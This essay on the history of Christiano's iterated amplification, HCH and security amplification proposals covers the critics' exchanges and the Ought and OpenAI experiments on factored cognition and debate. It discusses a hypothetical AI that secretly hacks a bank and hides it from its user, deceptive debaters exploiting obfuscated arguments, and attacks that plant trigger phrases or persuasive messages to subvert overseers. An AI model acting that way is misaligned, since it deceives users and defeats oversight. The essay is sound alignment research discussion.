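Dai extended the translation example in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, arguing that being helpful is a similar skill. A helpful person forms a picture of the user, works out what a request means, and weighs it against the user's other wishes. Dai argued that because people can't fully explain how they do this, workers who see only fragments would lose part of the skill. The group would then take requests too literally without noticing.

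Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. He considered this a failure of corrigibility, but Christiano considered it a failure of competence. Christiano would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. For him, a corrigible system helps the user stay informed and in control as well as it can, even if it isn't very capable.

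Dai concluded that he had seriously misunderstood, and added a note at the top of his post saying that Christiano used "corrigibility" differently. His mistake was understandable, because Christiano's own post on the subject said that a corrigible system would help its user make better decisions and stay in control of resources, which seems to require a lot of skill. Christiano agreed that his published writing made Dai's response reasonable. Dai drafted a correction for him that began "It actually means", but Christiano couldn't complete it because he still lacked a simple definition.

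Dai and Christiano had a similar problem with the example in which one copy asks what the user wants and another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Dai assumed that the description of the values would include any uncertainty about them. Christiano meant that the second question was itself a mistake, and that the second copy should ask what to do *given that* these values are its best guess.

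The difference matters even when the guess is probably right. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the guess is correct and −100 if it is wrong, and asking the user first subtracts 1. A copy that takes the guess as given expects 10 from acting and 9 from asking, so it acts. A copy that sees a 10% chance of error expects −1 from acting immediately ($0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100$) and 8 from asking first and acting only with approval ($0.9 \times 10 - 1$), so it asks.

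Dai estimated that the passage had probably confused more than 80% of readers, and said that one more sentence would have prevented this. Christiano accepted that it was confusing. But he didn't know exactly what the human overseer should do to be corrigible, so he didn't feel he could write that sentence well, and an editor who noticed it was missing couldn't have supplied it.

Once the meaning of the word was clear, Dai raised a different objection. He asked whether a small core of safe but limited workers could become good at understanding language and users as the group grew. Christiano said he hoped so. Dai suspected that the workers would only be following an algorithm someone else had written, in which case a computer might as well run it. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification could turn it into something competitive. He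 considered Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection, and they continued to disagree about whether such a core could be found.

### The missing third guarantee

Christiano's safety argument was an induction. He aimed to show that the first agent in the series has two guarantees, and that if one agent has them, so does the next. The *performance* guarantee is that the agent does well on average, and the *control* guarantee is that it never does incorrigible optimisation, whatever the input.

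In the thread under Alex Zhu's explainer, *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a commenter worked through one round of training. Suppose an amplified group has both the average-performance guarantee and the control guarantee, and trains a new model, $B$. Training may introduce incorrigible optimisation into $B$, which the group would have to notice and disapprove of. Neither guarantee ensures that it will, because a group that performs well on average can still miss an obscure case, and the control guarantee covers only the group's own optimisation.

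The commenter proposed a third guarantee. Write $D(A)$ for the claim that $A$ can supervise the next model safely, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the class of agents that the process produces. Then

$$D(A):\ \text{for every } B \in \mathcal{C},\ A \text{ can detect if } B \text{ violates the control guarantee or } D(B).$$

The definition refers to itself because $B$ will help supervise the next model. $B$ must behave well and also be able to catch a successor that doesn't, and the group training $B$ has to check for both.

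The commenter said the performance guarantee might already cover this, depending on which situations Christiano was averaging over, but thought it worth stating separately. The induction as written had a gap. The plan as a whole did address it, since Christiano had told Yudkowsky that informed oversight was a hard problem in its own right. But a reader who saw only the two guarantees couldn't tell that the proof depended on solving informed oversight.

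### A critic who read him correctly

Jessica Taylor had assessed the agenda in 2017, before most of these exchanges. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* set out Christiano's strategic assumptions as a deliberate caricature. He replied that he mostly agreed with the post's account of his position, but that he didn't assume powerful groups were unable to coordinate or treat power as a single quantity.

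Taylor's main criticism was that ALBA, Christiano's early training scheme, couldn't be analysed formally. To prove that amplification works, a theorist needs a mathematical model of people as reasoners with limited computing power. A scheme like HCH didn't work under any existing model, and even if it worked under a new one, it would be hard to show that real people fit that model. Supporters could only argue that each part was plausible. Taylor thought such arguments were hard to act on, because people who find something plausible rarely have a model detailed enough to lead to a proof.

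Christiano thought theorists could work with broader ideas such as optimisation power instead of modelling limited reasoners. He wanted an argument based on plausible assumptions about the world, with very good evidence for them, but didn't expect it to be fully formal. He expected to change the approach many more times before it succeeded or taught him something substantial.

Taylor and Christiano also disagreed about ALBA's scope. Taylor noted that ALBA could match only the abilities that a rival system gets from learning, which leaves out some kinds of search and logical reasoning. Christiano had already acknowledged this limit, but he thought learning was both the most urgent case and the hardest to make safe.

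Taylor's case suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle. Taylor described the agenda accurately and agreed with many of its intuitions but still didn't know how to make much more theoretical progress, so a clearer post wouldn't have helped much.

### One veto at a time

The public threads clarified terms that the original posts had left unclear. Dai's questions led Christiano to explain how he used "corrigible". A related discussion of what he meant by "alignment" continued offline and led to a new post on the definition. Later readers could follow these arguments too. One wrote that *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* was really helpful for understanding Christiano's ideas, because it put a sincere objection next to his reply.

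But the process was slow. When Zhu's explainer appeared, Yudkowsky didn't want to "invest huge amounts arguing" until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it. Another reader pointed him to the note near the top about Christiano's endorsement. Yudkowsky also guessed at where he and Christiano differed. Christiano answered several of his points, but said that a section on inspecting an AI's thoughts step by step responded to a misreading. He didn't think discussing that topic would be useful until other things were much clearer.

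An observer in the same thread found it hard to tell whether Christiano and Yudkowsky were getting anywhere. Progress seemed to come mostly from Christiano vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations, and there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. Suppose a proposal contains ten ambiguous points with two possible readings each, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ interpretations. A critic who guesses complete interpretations and hears only "no" needs about 500 guesses on average to find the right one, while asking about each point directly takes ten questions. Christiano usually explained his vetoes, so the real exchanges went much faster, but a list of definitions would still have saved work.

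The observer suggested that the two men spend a weekend together sorting out their confusions. Others replied that a private meeting might be more efficient, but that the field needed more people who could think like either of them, and outsiders couldn't learn from a conversation they didn't hear.

Others repeatedly had to ask Christiano what his terms meant, and he had trouble understanding his critics too. He didn't know exactly how hard Yudkowsky expected the problems to be, or why. Under Taylor's post, a commenter argued that nobody could be confident in a reasoning process with an opaque component, such as a learned imitation of a person. To find out what "opaque" meant, Christiano asked whether the same argument would count against using a toaster if he had watched an engineer design and build it and had then tested it, but had no philosophical or mathematical understanding of the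 design process.

Christiano and Dai disagreed about how much effort definitions deserved. Christiano thought more precise definitions would be useful, but that progress on the problem came first and would make them easier to write. Dai replied that he wanted to contribute to that progress but couldn't while he was confused about what the words meant, and he thought this probably applied to other people too. A moderator who praised Yudkowsky's post saw a similar trade-off, suggesting that a more formal version would have been better but might have taken twice as much effort to write.

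These critics found serious problems despite the unclear writing. But Yudkowsky, Dai and Taylor had all discussed the ideas with Christiano in private as well as in public. A critic who had only the posts would have had fewer chances to notice a misreading before building an argument on it.

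## Which ideas were tested on people and on models

Christiano's critics doubted that people who each see a small part of a hard problem can solve it together. He thought practical trials would soon settle the question. In his October 2016 post on security amplification, he wrote that meta-execution is "very easy to implement" with people in place of the agents, and he expected many of the open issues to become obvious with some experience.

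He had already spent part of a summer on dwimmer, an experimental programming system built around meta-execution, and the work left him "significantly more optimistic" about the post's claims. He was less sure that it was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. His report is a few sentences long and mentions no tasks, error rates or attacks.

A dwimmer user types questions in English, with the data in brackets. One sample question asks for the sum of the squares of a list containing 7 and the length of the word "hello". A worker could ask one helper for the length and others for the squares, then reply with 74. As in strong HCH, each answer comes with a channel for follow-up questions, and using the channel doesn't change it. The program stores rules for how to respond, and users can replace a rule that gave a bad result with a better one.

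Those rules were in a database separate from the code. In *dwimmer*, Christiano called the program a rough prototype and warned that "essentially nothing will work out of the box." Another researcher could download the program, but not the accumulated answers on which he based his optimism.

### Ten minutes each

Ought set out to test whether people can divide up hard thinking. By July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal experiments in which one person used Mosaic, its web app for recursive question-answering. Ought regretted building the app before working out the concepts, because it would have to rewrite large parts of the code, and thought it should already have tried a simple experiment with several people. This is direct evidence that unfinished ideas delayed a test. By December, Ought (2018) had a second, lighter app called Relay, which let people split up the work however they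 liked.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler between September and November 2018. Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles that call for a short program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed both to someone new to the problem.

The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40. By that rough standard the relay was very inefficient. But there was no controlled comparison, and 15 of the problems had at most five players each, so they received less than an hour of work.

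Some chains went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer in three attempts. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by one part in a hundred million. The longest chain took 41 players nearly seven hours and failed, at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody managed to find in ten minutes.

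One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for whoever came next. Every newcomer lost time to the last player's unclear notes, which is a small-scale example of Olah and Carter's research debt.

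The relay differed from HCH in that it was a chain rather than a tree, and every player could read the whole problem. Goldhaber concluded that the relay provided little evidence on the larger question, because he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

How bad the result looks also depends on what it is compared with. Critics compared the relay with one person working for an hour or more. Amplification only requires the group to do better than one member working alone. Christiano and colleagues wrote that even if ten agents together did just 10% better than one, the next model would have something to learn from. A lone player with ten minutes would probably have solved very few of these problems, so the relay's four solutions may meet that requirement. They don't show that the method could compete on cost with other ways of training AI.

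### Checking answers in pieces

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the checking of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already produce a good answer, people don't need to reproduce that ability by splitting up the task. Ought also wanted a way to score answers, because a model that can't copy its teacher exactly needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts are better.

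The new experiment was a game about music reviews. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and proposed different answers. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to each question, and another judge chose between those answers in the same way.

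With six questions per judge, a tree can contain $6 + 36 = 42$ subquestions after two levels. One tree that reached 42 subquestions took 195 assignments by 22 people, ran for more than two months and never produced an answer. Ought then tried a version in which the experts agreed to follow a single path, as in debate.

Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but most of the strategies that emerged suited only this game. Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts which procedure to use for choosing between their answers, and then following it. Ought thought this and several other strategies were promising, but none seemed sufficient, and Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

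Ought (2020) followed this with a smaller test that was certain to end. An employee read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The employee supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

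The final analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly on 20 of 51. With two-level arguments and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. It was right on 34 of the 49 claims, compared with 25 for rejecting every claim.

Those settings determined how to combine several people's estimates and how high the result had to be. Ought chose them after seeing the data, so they should be treated with some caution. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55% rather than 69%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and arguments with two levels weren't clearly better than arguments with one.

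Requiring every step to pass also rejects many sound arguments. The two-level arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a sound argument passes about 64% of the time ($0.9^{4.2}$). Adding levels lowers this rate unless individual judgments become more reliable.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. The whole review made this clear, but its evidence was scattered, and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation that corrected the impression. In Ought's notation, the short quotation $q$ made the false claim $S$ look likely, while the full text $t$ made it very unlikely:

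$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A harmless review became misleading when the judges saw only parts of it. This is a problem for security amplification, which relies on showing workers only small pieces, because an attacker could deliberately look for such passages.

Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later found them inconclusive and asked whether any further update was coming. Ought had already ended the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to building Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. One of Ought's founders later presented Elicit as the same line of work with language models in place of people. By then Elicit was splitting research questions into steps such as finding papers, answering from an abstract and combining the answers.

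### Debates between people

While Ought worked on short arguments, a group at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules that would let a non-expert judge get correct and helpful answers from experts. Early debates exposed several tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word, wait for the reply and then choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers added cross-examination to counter this. They also asked judges which answer was better, rather than which was true, because truth often depended on definitions.

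In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a false argument hides an error that is very hard to locate. They thought the problem might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be correct. Judges who check the steps separately, as in Ought's film-review test, would accept all of them, even though the argument fails. A judge could instead reject every argument that might contain such an error, but then honest debaters with long, correct arguments would lose too.

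This experiment had the clearest effect on later research of all the human experiments, because theorists then designed debate protocols around the problem. It was valuable because people actively tried to win with false arguments, and researchers could see that the tactic worked without measuring an average score.

In separate work, Parrish and colleagues tested arguments on online workers who made quick judgments. They first found that seeing one argument for each of two answers didn't make the workers more accurate on reading questions when they had limited access to the passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, which didn't help either. Two turns are a small part of a full debate, so this result is stronger evidence against short exchanges with hurried judges than against debate in general.

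### Programs in the human's place

The 2018 paper on iterated amplification avoided the difficulties of human workers by replacing the person with a short program. In one of the five tasks, a neural network sees a permutation $\sigma$, a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, and has to work out where item $x$ ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program splits the question roughly in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

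For 13 shuffles, the program queries the network for where $x$ is after six, queries it again for where that item is after another six, and looks up the last shuffle. The network's answers are random at first, but the program can work out two or three shuffles by looking up one at a time, so the network learns those first. The program can then use the network's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, which the network learns next, and so on for longer sequences. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a graph of 64 points.

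Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown and needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. A second network learned to imitate the program, so the researchers didn't have to consult the program itself for every training question.

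The five tasks needed 67,000 consultations altogether. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would have finished in about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. People could have done this, but they would only have been following a rule the researchers already knew. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

They also didn't test the protection that meta-execution is supposed to provide. The splitting program never received the whole problem, but the trained network did and could solve it in its own way. If a worker is safe only because it receives small pieces, a model that learns the group's answers from complete inputs may not be safe.

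Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded most recently, then searched Google for answers to the parts. Ought reported in 2019 that the system correctly answered about 30% of a standard set of such questions. On questions that called for a numerical estimate, a model's next step matched a person's only 15% of the time.

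In 2021 OpenAI applied the approach to summarising books, a task people care about. A language model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. If each passage has 1,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source, a book of 100,000 words needs 111 summaries: 100 of passages, ten of groups of summaries and one of the whole book. People could judge a single step without reading the book, which is the main promise of amplification.

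The task still suited the method unusually well, because a book has a fixed order and the researchers could decide in advance how to divide it. But the method could run into the same difficulty that Dai's translator had with a sentence. A detail in chapter two may look unimportant until chapter thirty, and by then the summary may have dropped it.

### Wentworth and the infinite bureaucracy

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that experiments were hardly necessary, because ordinary working life already showed that people are bad at splitting up thinking. He described his post as an uncharitable rant that gave his intuitions rather than his considered view. He wrote that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy. Its supporters expect it to work better than real ones because all the copies want to help. He replied that most real bureaucrats want to help too, and that their organisations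 struggle because coordination is scarce.

Wentworth took the relay game as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. That may have happened, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe players who built on earlier work, as in Prize Strings. Wentworth also recalled hearing about the experiment in the summer of 2019, before it took place, and expecting it to fail. The relay had ended in November 2018, so he either misremembered the date or had a different experiment in mind.

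Wentworth's other evidence came from business. A company owner who knows what a contract should achieve can work with a lawyer who knows the law, but he expected an owner with legal training to write a much better contract. He used this to argue against "sandwiching", Ajeya Cotra's proposal to test whether a person without expertise and a knowledgeable AI can together match an expert. One commenter objected that sandwiching can score any method of oversight, including methods that don't split anything up.

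Dai replied that economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' different interests. If everyone in the tree has the same goal and labour is free, most of those explanations no longer apply. Wentworth had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed to pay the house a small charge for each unit of infection risk. Even among people with the same aims, it took a lot of effort to find out how much an action would burden someone else.

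Rohin Shah argued that AI might do better, partly because a human organisation has to train every new member, while developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it in every copy of a model. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depended on such procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority. Shah also noted that after 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the model would approximate a group of $2^{100}$ agents, or about $10^{30}$. Wentworth saw no reason to expect a larger bureaucracy to work better.

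Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He expected one hard problem to take more than 50 times as long as it would take him, which would require at least 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more doable, and he would have been more optimistic with 30 minutes per player. Since he foresaw the poor result and still had hopes for amplification, he had little reason to change his mind after the relay.

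A commenter familiar with Ought's work added that Ought had chosen tasks where success would support a case for safety. Failure on such tasks, with few people and no automation, doesn't show that much larger trees would fail. This defence is fair, but it makes the idea hard to test. Supporters who attribute each failure to a tree that was too small should say what result would change their minds.

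Wentworth's most specific objection was to the size of the tree. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each level may pass it on. Even if only one reply in a billion were like this, a tree of $10^{30}$ workers would produce $10^{21}$ such replies, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top. Christiano had raised a similar worry about ideas that spread well within a group. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, hoped that careful choice and control of the people in the tree would prevent this problem. The relay's longest chain had 41 players, far too few to test either view.

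### Weak models as supervisors

Language models can now take the place of both the workers and the system they supervise. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tests weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from the answers of weaker models and, ideally, outperforms them. The researchers trained several weak models on problems of human-level difficulty, combined the models' predictions one token (a fragment of text) at a time, and used the result to train a stronger model on harder problems. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

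This supports one assumption behind amplification, that a group of weak supervisors can teach better than one. But the weak models don't split up the question or exchange information. The method is therefore closer to the voting in reliability amplification, and it has the same weakness when one input misleads every model.

The 2025 and 2026 work on debate protocols consists mainly of theorems and treats the human judge as an oracle, so it can't provide the missing evidence about people.

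### The missing security test

None of these experiments measured whether meta-execution makes attacks harder to find. Such a test would compare the number of attempts attackers need to fool one worker with the number they need to fool a group of similar workers. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the number of attempts needed. The music-review game came closest, because a malicious expert tried to mislead the judges, but Ought didn't compare the group with a single judge who read the whole text.

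A rough version would have required fairly few resources. The organisers could have told every worker to answer wrongly after reading "not playing solitaire", then asked attackers who didn't know the phrase to search for a message that caused failures. They could have counted the attempts against one worker and against a group that saw messages in pieces. This would have covered only the simplest of Christiano's three imaginary attacks. To test persuasive arguments and faulty intuitions, the organisers would first have needed to agree on what counts as a bad answer, which he had left open.

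Neither clear writing nor ease of testing explains which ideas were tested. Meta-execution was more concrete than most of the proposals, with four defined operations and a working program, and Christiano thought it was easy to try with people, but its only test was his own informal trial. Debate was tested even though the project needed paid contractors and many long games.

The experiments with published scores also all had answers that were easy to mark. Project Euler checks solutions automatically, the film experts had read the reviews, and the 2018 tasks had known solutions. Security amplification had no comparable way to check answers. Priorities probably mattered too, since Christiano was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all, and it made sense to test that before testing its security. There were too few projects to separate these explanations.

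| Idea | Closest test | Result | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH and factored cognition | Relay game, 2018 | Four of 40 problems solved | Trees of workers who see only their own part |
| Splitting up evaluation | Film-review claims, published 2020 | 34 of 49 correct with the best settings | Deep trees and settings chosen in advance |
| Iterated amplification | Five algorithmic tasks, 2018 | Nearly as fast as training on correct answers | People doing the splitting, and tasks without known answers |
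| Iterated amplification | Book summaries, 2021 | A way to supervise long summaries step by step | Tasks with no obvious way to divide them |
| Debate | Games between people, around 2020 | Discovery of the obfuscated arguments problem | A reliable remedy |
| Reliability amplification | Combined weak models, 2025 | A better-trained strong model | Groups that plan and act together |
| Meta-execution | dwimmer | Christiano became more optimistic | Any published measurement |
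| Security amplification | None | None | Whether attacks become harder to find |

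## Scattered writing and the ideas that dropped out of discussion

Nobody measured whether security amplification works, and after 2020 hardly anyone on the main alignment forums mentioned it. HCH, which Christiano introduced in the same year as security amplification, stayed in use. The HCH post confused people too, so comparing the two ideas helps to show how much poor writing matters.

### Where the ideas were published

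Christiano first published the essays on his own blog. The essay on HCH appeared on LessWrong two years and ten months later, and the one on security amplification after two years and three months. The votes and comments on LessWrong's list of posts about iterated amplification, the approach Christiano led, give a rough measure of interest.

| Post | Date on the forum | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
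| Meta-execution | 1 November 2018 | 20 | 1 |
| HCH | 25 November 2018 | 39 | 9 |
| Reliability amplification | 31 January 2019 | 24 | 3 |
| Security amplification | 6 February 2019 | 21 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's critique of the whole approach | 19 May 2018 | 124 | 54 |
| Zhu's FAQ on the whole approach | 1 July 2018 | 128 | 74 |

Meta-execution is dated nine days before the preface to the series, but according to a note under the security amplification post, it was planned for 8 February 2019. The earlier date may be when someone saved the draft. Sorting the list by date puts meta-execution before HCH, one of its ingredients, while the planned order puts security amplification two days before meta-execution, the mechanism it relies on.

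The list also omits Christiano's posts on annotated functional programming and strong HCH, two of the ingredients of meta-execution, and his *Universality and security amplification*, which contains the five-part argument that a group could be harder to attack than its members. He put part of a worked example for that argument in a separate document, and the commands for his program were in the code repository's README. Anyone who wanted to judge whether meta-execution improves security therefore needed at least nine texts, counting the code and the worked example.

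Combining the scattered writing would have taken a lot of work. Issa Rice logged 89 hours on turning one forum post into a paper. Rice guessed that writing the post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking. LessWrong's list has 14 posts by Christiano, excluding the preface, a prize announcement and a link to a published paper. At Rice's rate, converting all of them would take about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks. That estimate is probably too high, because some posts are only a page long, but even half of it would be almost four months of a researcher's time.

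Much of the criticism was also hard to find or unwritten. Dai estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and worried that it looked more promising only because fewer people had scrutinised it. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked into the approach without writing down their criticisms. But when Christiano offered a prize in March 2018 for problems with his approach, the announcement drew 63 comments.

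### Guides made by readers

Rice's personal wiki has a list of 28 terms that Christiano used frequently, some with several variants but none with a definition. HCH appears under four names. The list includes security amplification, reliability amplification and universality, but not meta-execution, so even a careful reader left out the mechanism behind the security argument.

Rice also indexed the debates. *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (Rice, 2018) collects exchanges on subjects from decision theory and metaethics to corrigibility. *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (Rice, 2018) followed three weeks later and lists exchanges chronologically. Both were on the Cause Prioritization Wiki, while the list of terms was on Rice's personal wiki and Rice's questions about amplification were on LessWrong. *Portfolio of Issa Rice* links to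 the questions and to "a bunch of scattered thoughts" on the personal wiki. A newcomer therefore had to visit several sites to find the guides to Christiano's writing.

A reader could use these indexes to find where Dai and Christiano argued about corrigibility, but the indexes couldn't show which of his statements Christiano had since given up. That is why Nguyen had trouble with Christiano's 2018 remark about corrigibility and alignment.

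Other readers kept writing introductions to amplification for more than four years after the series ended. Rafael Harth published a guide to amplification and debate in November 2020, a user called Gabe M published a post with "Re-Explained" in the title in May 2022, and Charbel-Raphaël wrote a beginners' guide to splitting up tasks in July 2023. Neither meta-execution nor security appears in any of these titles.

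### Names that changed

The scheme went by several names. Taylor's 2017 *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* discusses "ALBA in particular". Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* uses both "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". OpenAI's announcement of the 2018 paper used "iterated amplification", and many people kept writing "IDA".

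The terms ALBA and iterated amplification overlapped in meaning, but ALBA was one early training scheme, while iterated amplification became a very general framework. Taylor objected that theorists couldn't analyse ALBA without a mathematical model of human reasoning. Readers had to work out whether this objection also applied to iterated amplification. It mostly did, since that framework usually involved a person too.

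The term "factored evaluation" came into use before most people could read a full account of it. Ought turned to splitting up the work of checking answers in March 2019, and by September Rice was comparing factored evaluation with seven other proposals. Ought's detailed report on its film-review test came out in 2020. Until then, readers had to classify factored evaluation without seeing how people did it in practice.

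Changing names also make it hard to tell when people stopped working on an idea. A critic complained that Christiano had never seriously dealt with certain objections to amplification. Christiano replied that he had addressed them in the posts on security and reliability amplification, and that his most relevant text was a later post on universality and consequentialism within HCH. He saw these texts as continuing the same work, but a search for "security amplification" could easily miss the later one.

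### The note on meta-execution

Christiano added a note to the security amplification post saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, but he gave no date or reason and left the rest of the post unchanged. In the conclusion, he still proposes meta-execution as the method and says that whether it can work at all is "currently an open question". In the next post of the series, he introduces it as "my current proposal" for amplifying both capability and security. Someone reading the two posts today therefore finds conflicting accounts of whether meta-execution is viable.

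*Universality and security amplification* contains two possible reasons for the note, though Christiano doesn't connect either to it. Dai's translation example exposed a loss of abilities, which Christiano hoped the system could make up for by learning from outside sources. But an attacker might have written some of that material, and he acknowledged that using outside knowledge involves a trade-off between benefits and risks. He thought this wouldn't remove the problem but might separate it from the problem of training the agent.

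The other possible reason is that a group can become incorrigible through a series of innocent-looking steps. Christiano wrote that the human operator would have to do more than "just 'being sensible'" to prevent this. He expected things to go well mainly because he expected progress on the theory.

Either reason would explain the words "on its own", but the two problems would need different solutions. A researcher might look for a safe way to learn from outside sources if the problem were lost abilities, whereas the priority would be a theory of corrigibility if the problem were incorrigible groups.

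Christiano also hoped that researchers would find an explicit core for reasoning, a small set of simple questions whose answers, used often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use a core people understood, and that otherwise it would use a messy one learned from humans.

He also suspected that a good way of splitting questions would have the structure of a *small-set expander*, a network in which every small group of points has many neighbours outside the group. In his scheme, this means that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of original questions. If 100 subquestions could have come from 3,200 originals, for instance, the originals outnumber them by 32 to one, or five bits, which is how much information each split had to discard in his earlier calculation.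 He called this an important question and expected to return to it.

Barnes and Christiano described debate's obfuscated arguments problem in a detailed post, about a 16-minute read, that theorists could work from. For meta-execution, theorists had only one sentence, which didn't identify what had failed.

### A question years later

A commenter under the security amplification post later asked why security amplification and meta-execution were "rarely talked about these days". A search of LessWrong had found one passing reference to either phrase in three years. Nguyen discussed security amplification at some length in August 2020, so if the search was accurate, the question probably dates from the second half of 2023 or later.

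The commenter wondered whether people no longer thought the problem was important, whether it was too hard and nobody had new ideas, or whether the field had too many problems and too few researchers. They didn't suggest unclear writing as a reason. One person, speaking only for themselves, replied that these approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. Wentworth had made much the same objection to HCH. Neither the commenter nor the person who replied mentioned Christiano's note near the top of the same page.

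The question and the reply are the only two comments on the forum version, so the post seems to have received none there until someone asked why nobody was discussing it. Readers had been able to comment on the original blog, and Dai and others had argued about related posts elsewhere, but forum users had discussed security amplification very little to begin with.

### Why the discussion stopped

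The list of posts on iterated amplification gives an approximate timeline. It has only 62 entries, and users decide which posts belong on it, so small differences between years don't mean much.

| Year | Posted by Christiano alone | Posted by others or jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 13 |
| 2019 | 9 | 5 |
| 2020 | 0 | 9 |
| 2021 | 0 | 6 |
| 2022 | 0 | 7 |
| 2023 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 to early 2025 | 0 | 2 |

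Christiano's last entry on amplification was the post on security amplification, dated 6 February 2019, though he co-wrote two posts on debate in 2020. Other people continued to write six to nine posts a year until the end of 2022. The work on security amplification had depended heavily on Christiano, so his departure can explain why nobody extended it, but not all of the later decline in posts about amplification generally.

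Christiano moved on at least partly because of what he had learned. When he was asked in *AMA* in 2021 which work he was proudest of, he named two candidates. One was making it practical to train AI with human feedback. The other was a line of theory that began with approval-directed agents, led to iterated amplification, and ended with "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and a new research project. He didn't list the limits in that answer or mention meta-execution.

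By the time of his interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Paul Christiano had left OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center. He wanted its first recruits to work on the kind of theory he did, and put the chance of finding an algorithm that "really looks on paper like it should just work" at about 50%. The centre's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, included a counterexample to both debate and amplification. He discussed research on a new proof system that might help by explaining a model's behaviour in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He was still looking for a theoretical solution but no longer expected amplification alone to provide it.

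This makes it hard to tell whether the work ended because of the flaw or because Christiano changed projects. If he had found a fatal problem with meta-execution, it was sensible to move on. But the problem he reported affected one method of achieving security amplification, and he still thought his basic approach to that goal was plausible. Another researcher could have tried a different method if the reason for the first failure had been easy to find.

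Changes in machine learning are a weaker explanation. They made meta-execution easier to try in some respects, because developers can copy, save and restart language models. In April 2023, Michaël Trazzi asked on LessWrong whether AutoGPT, an early program in which a language model set itself a series of tasks, should encourage more research on iterated amplification. The question received five comments, and the list shows no revival afterwards.

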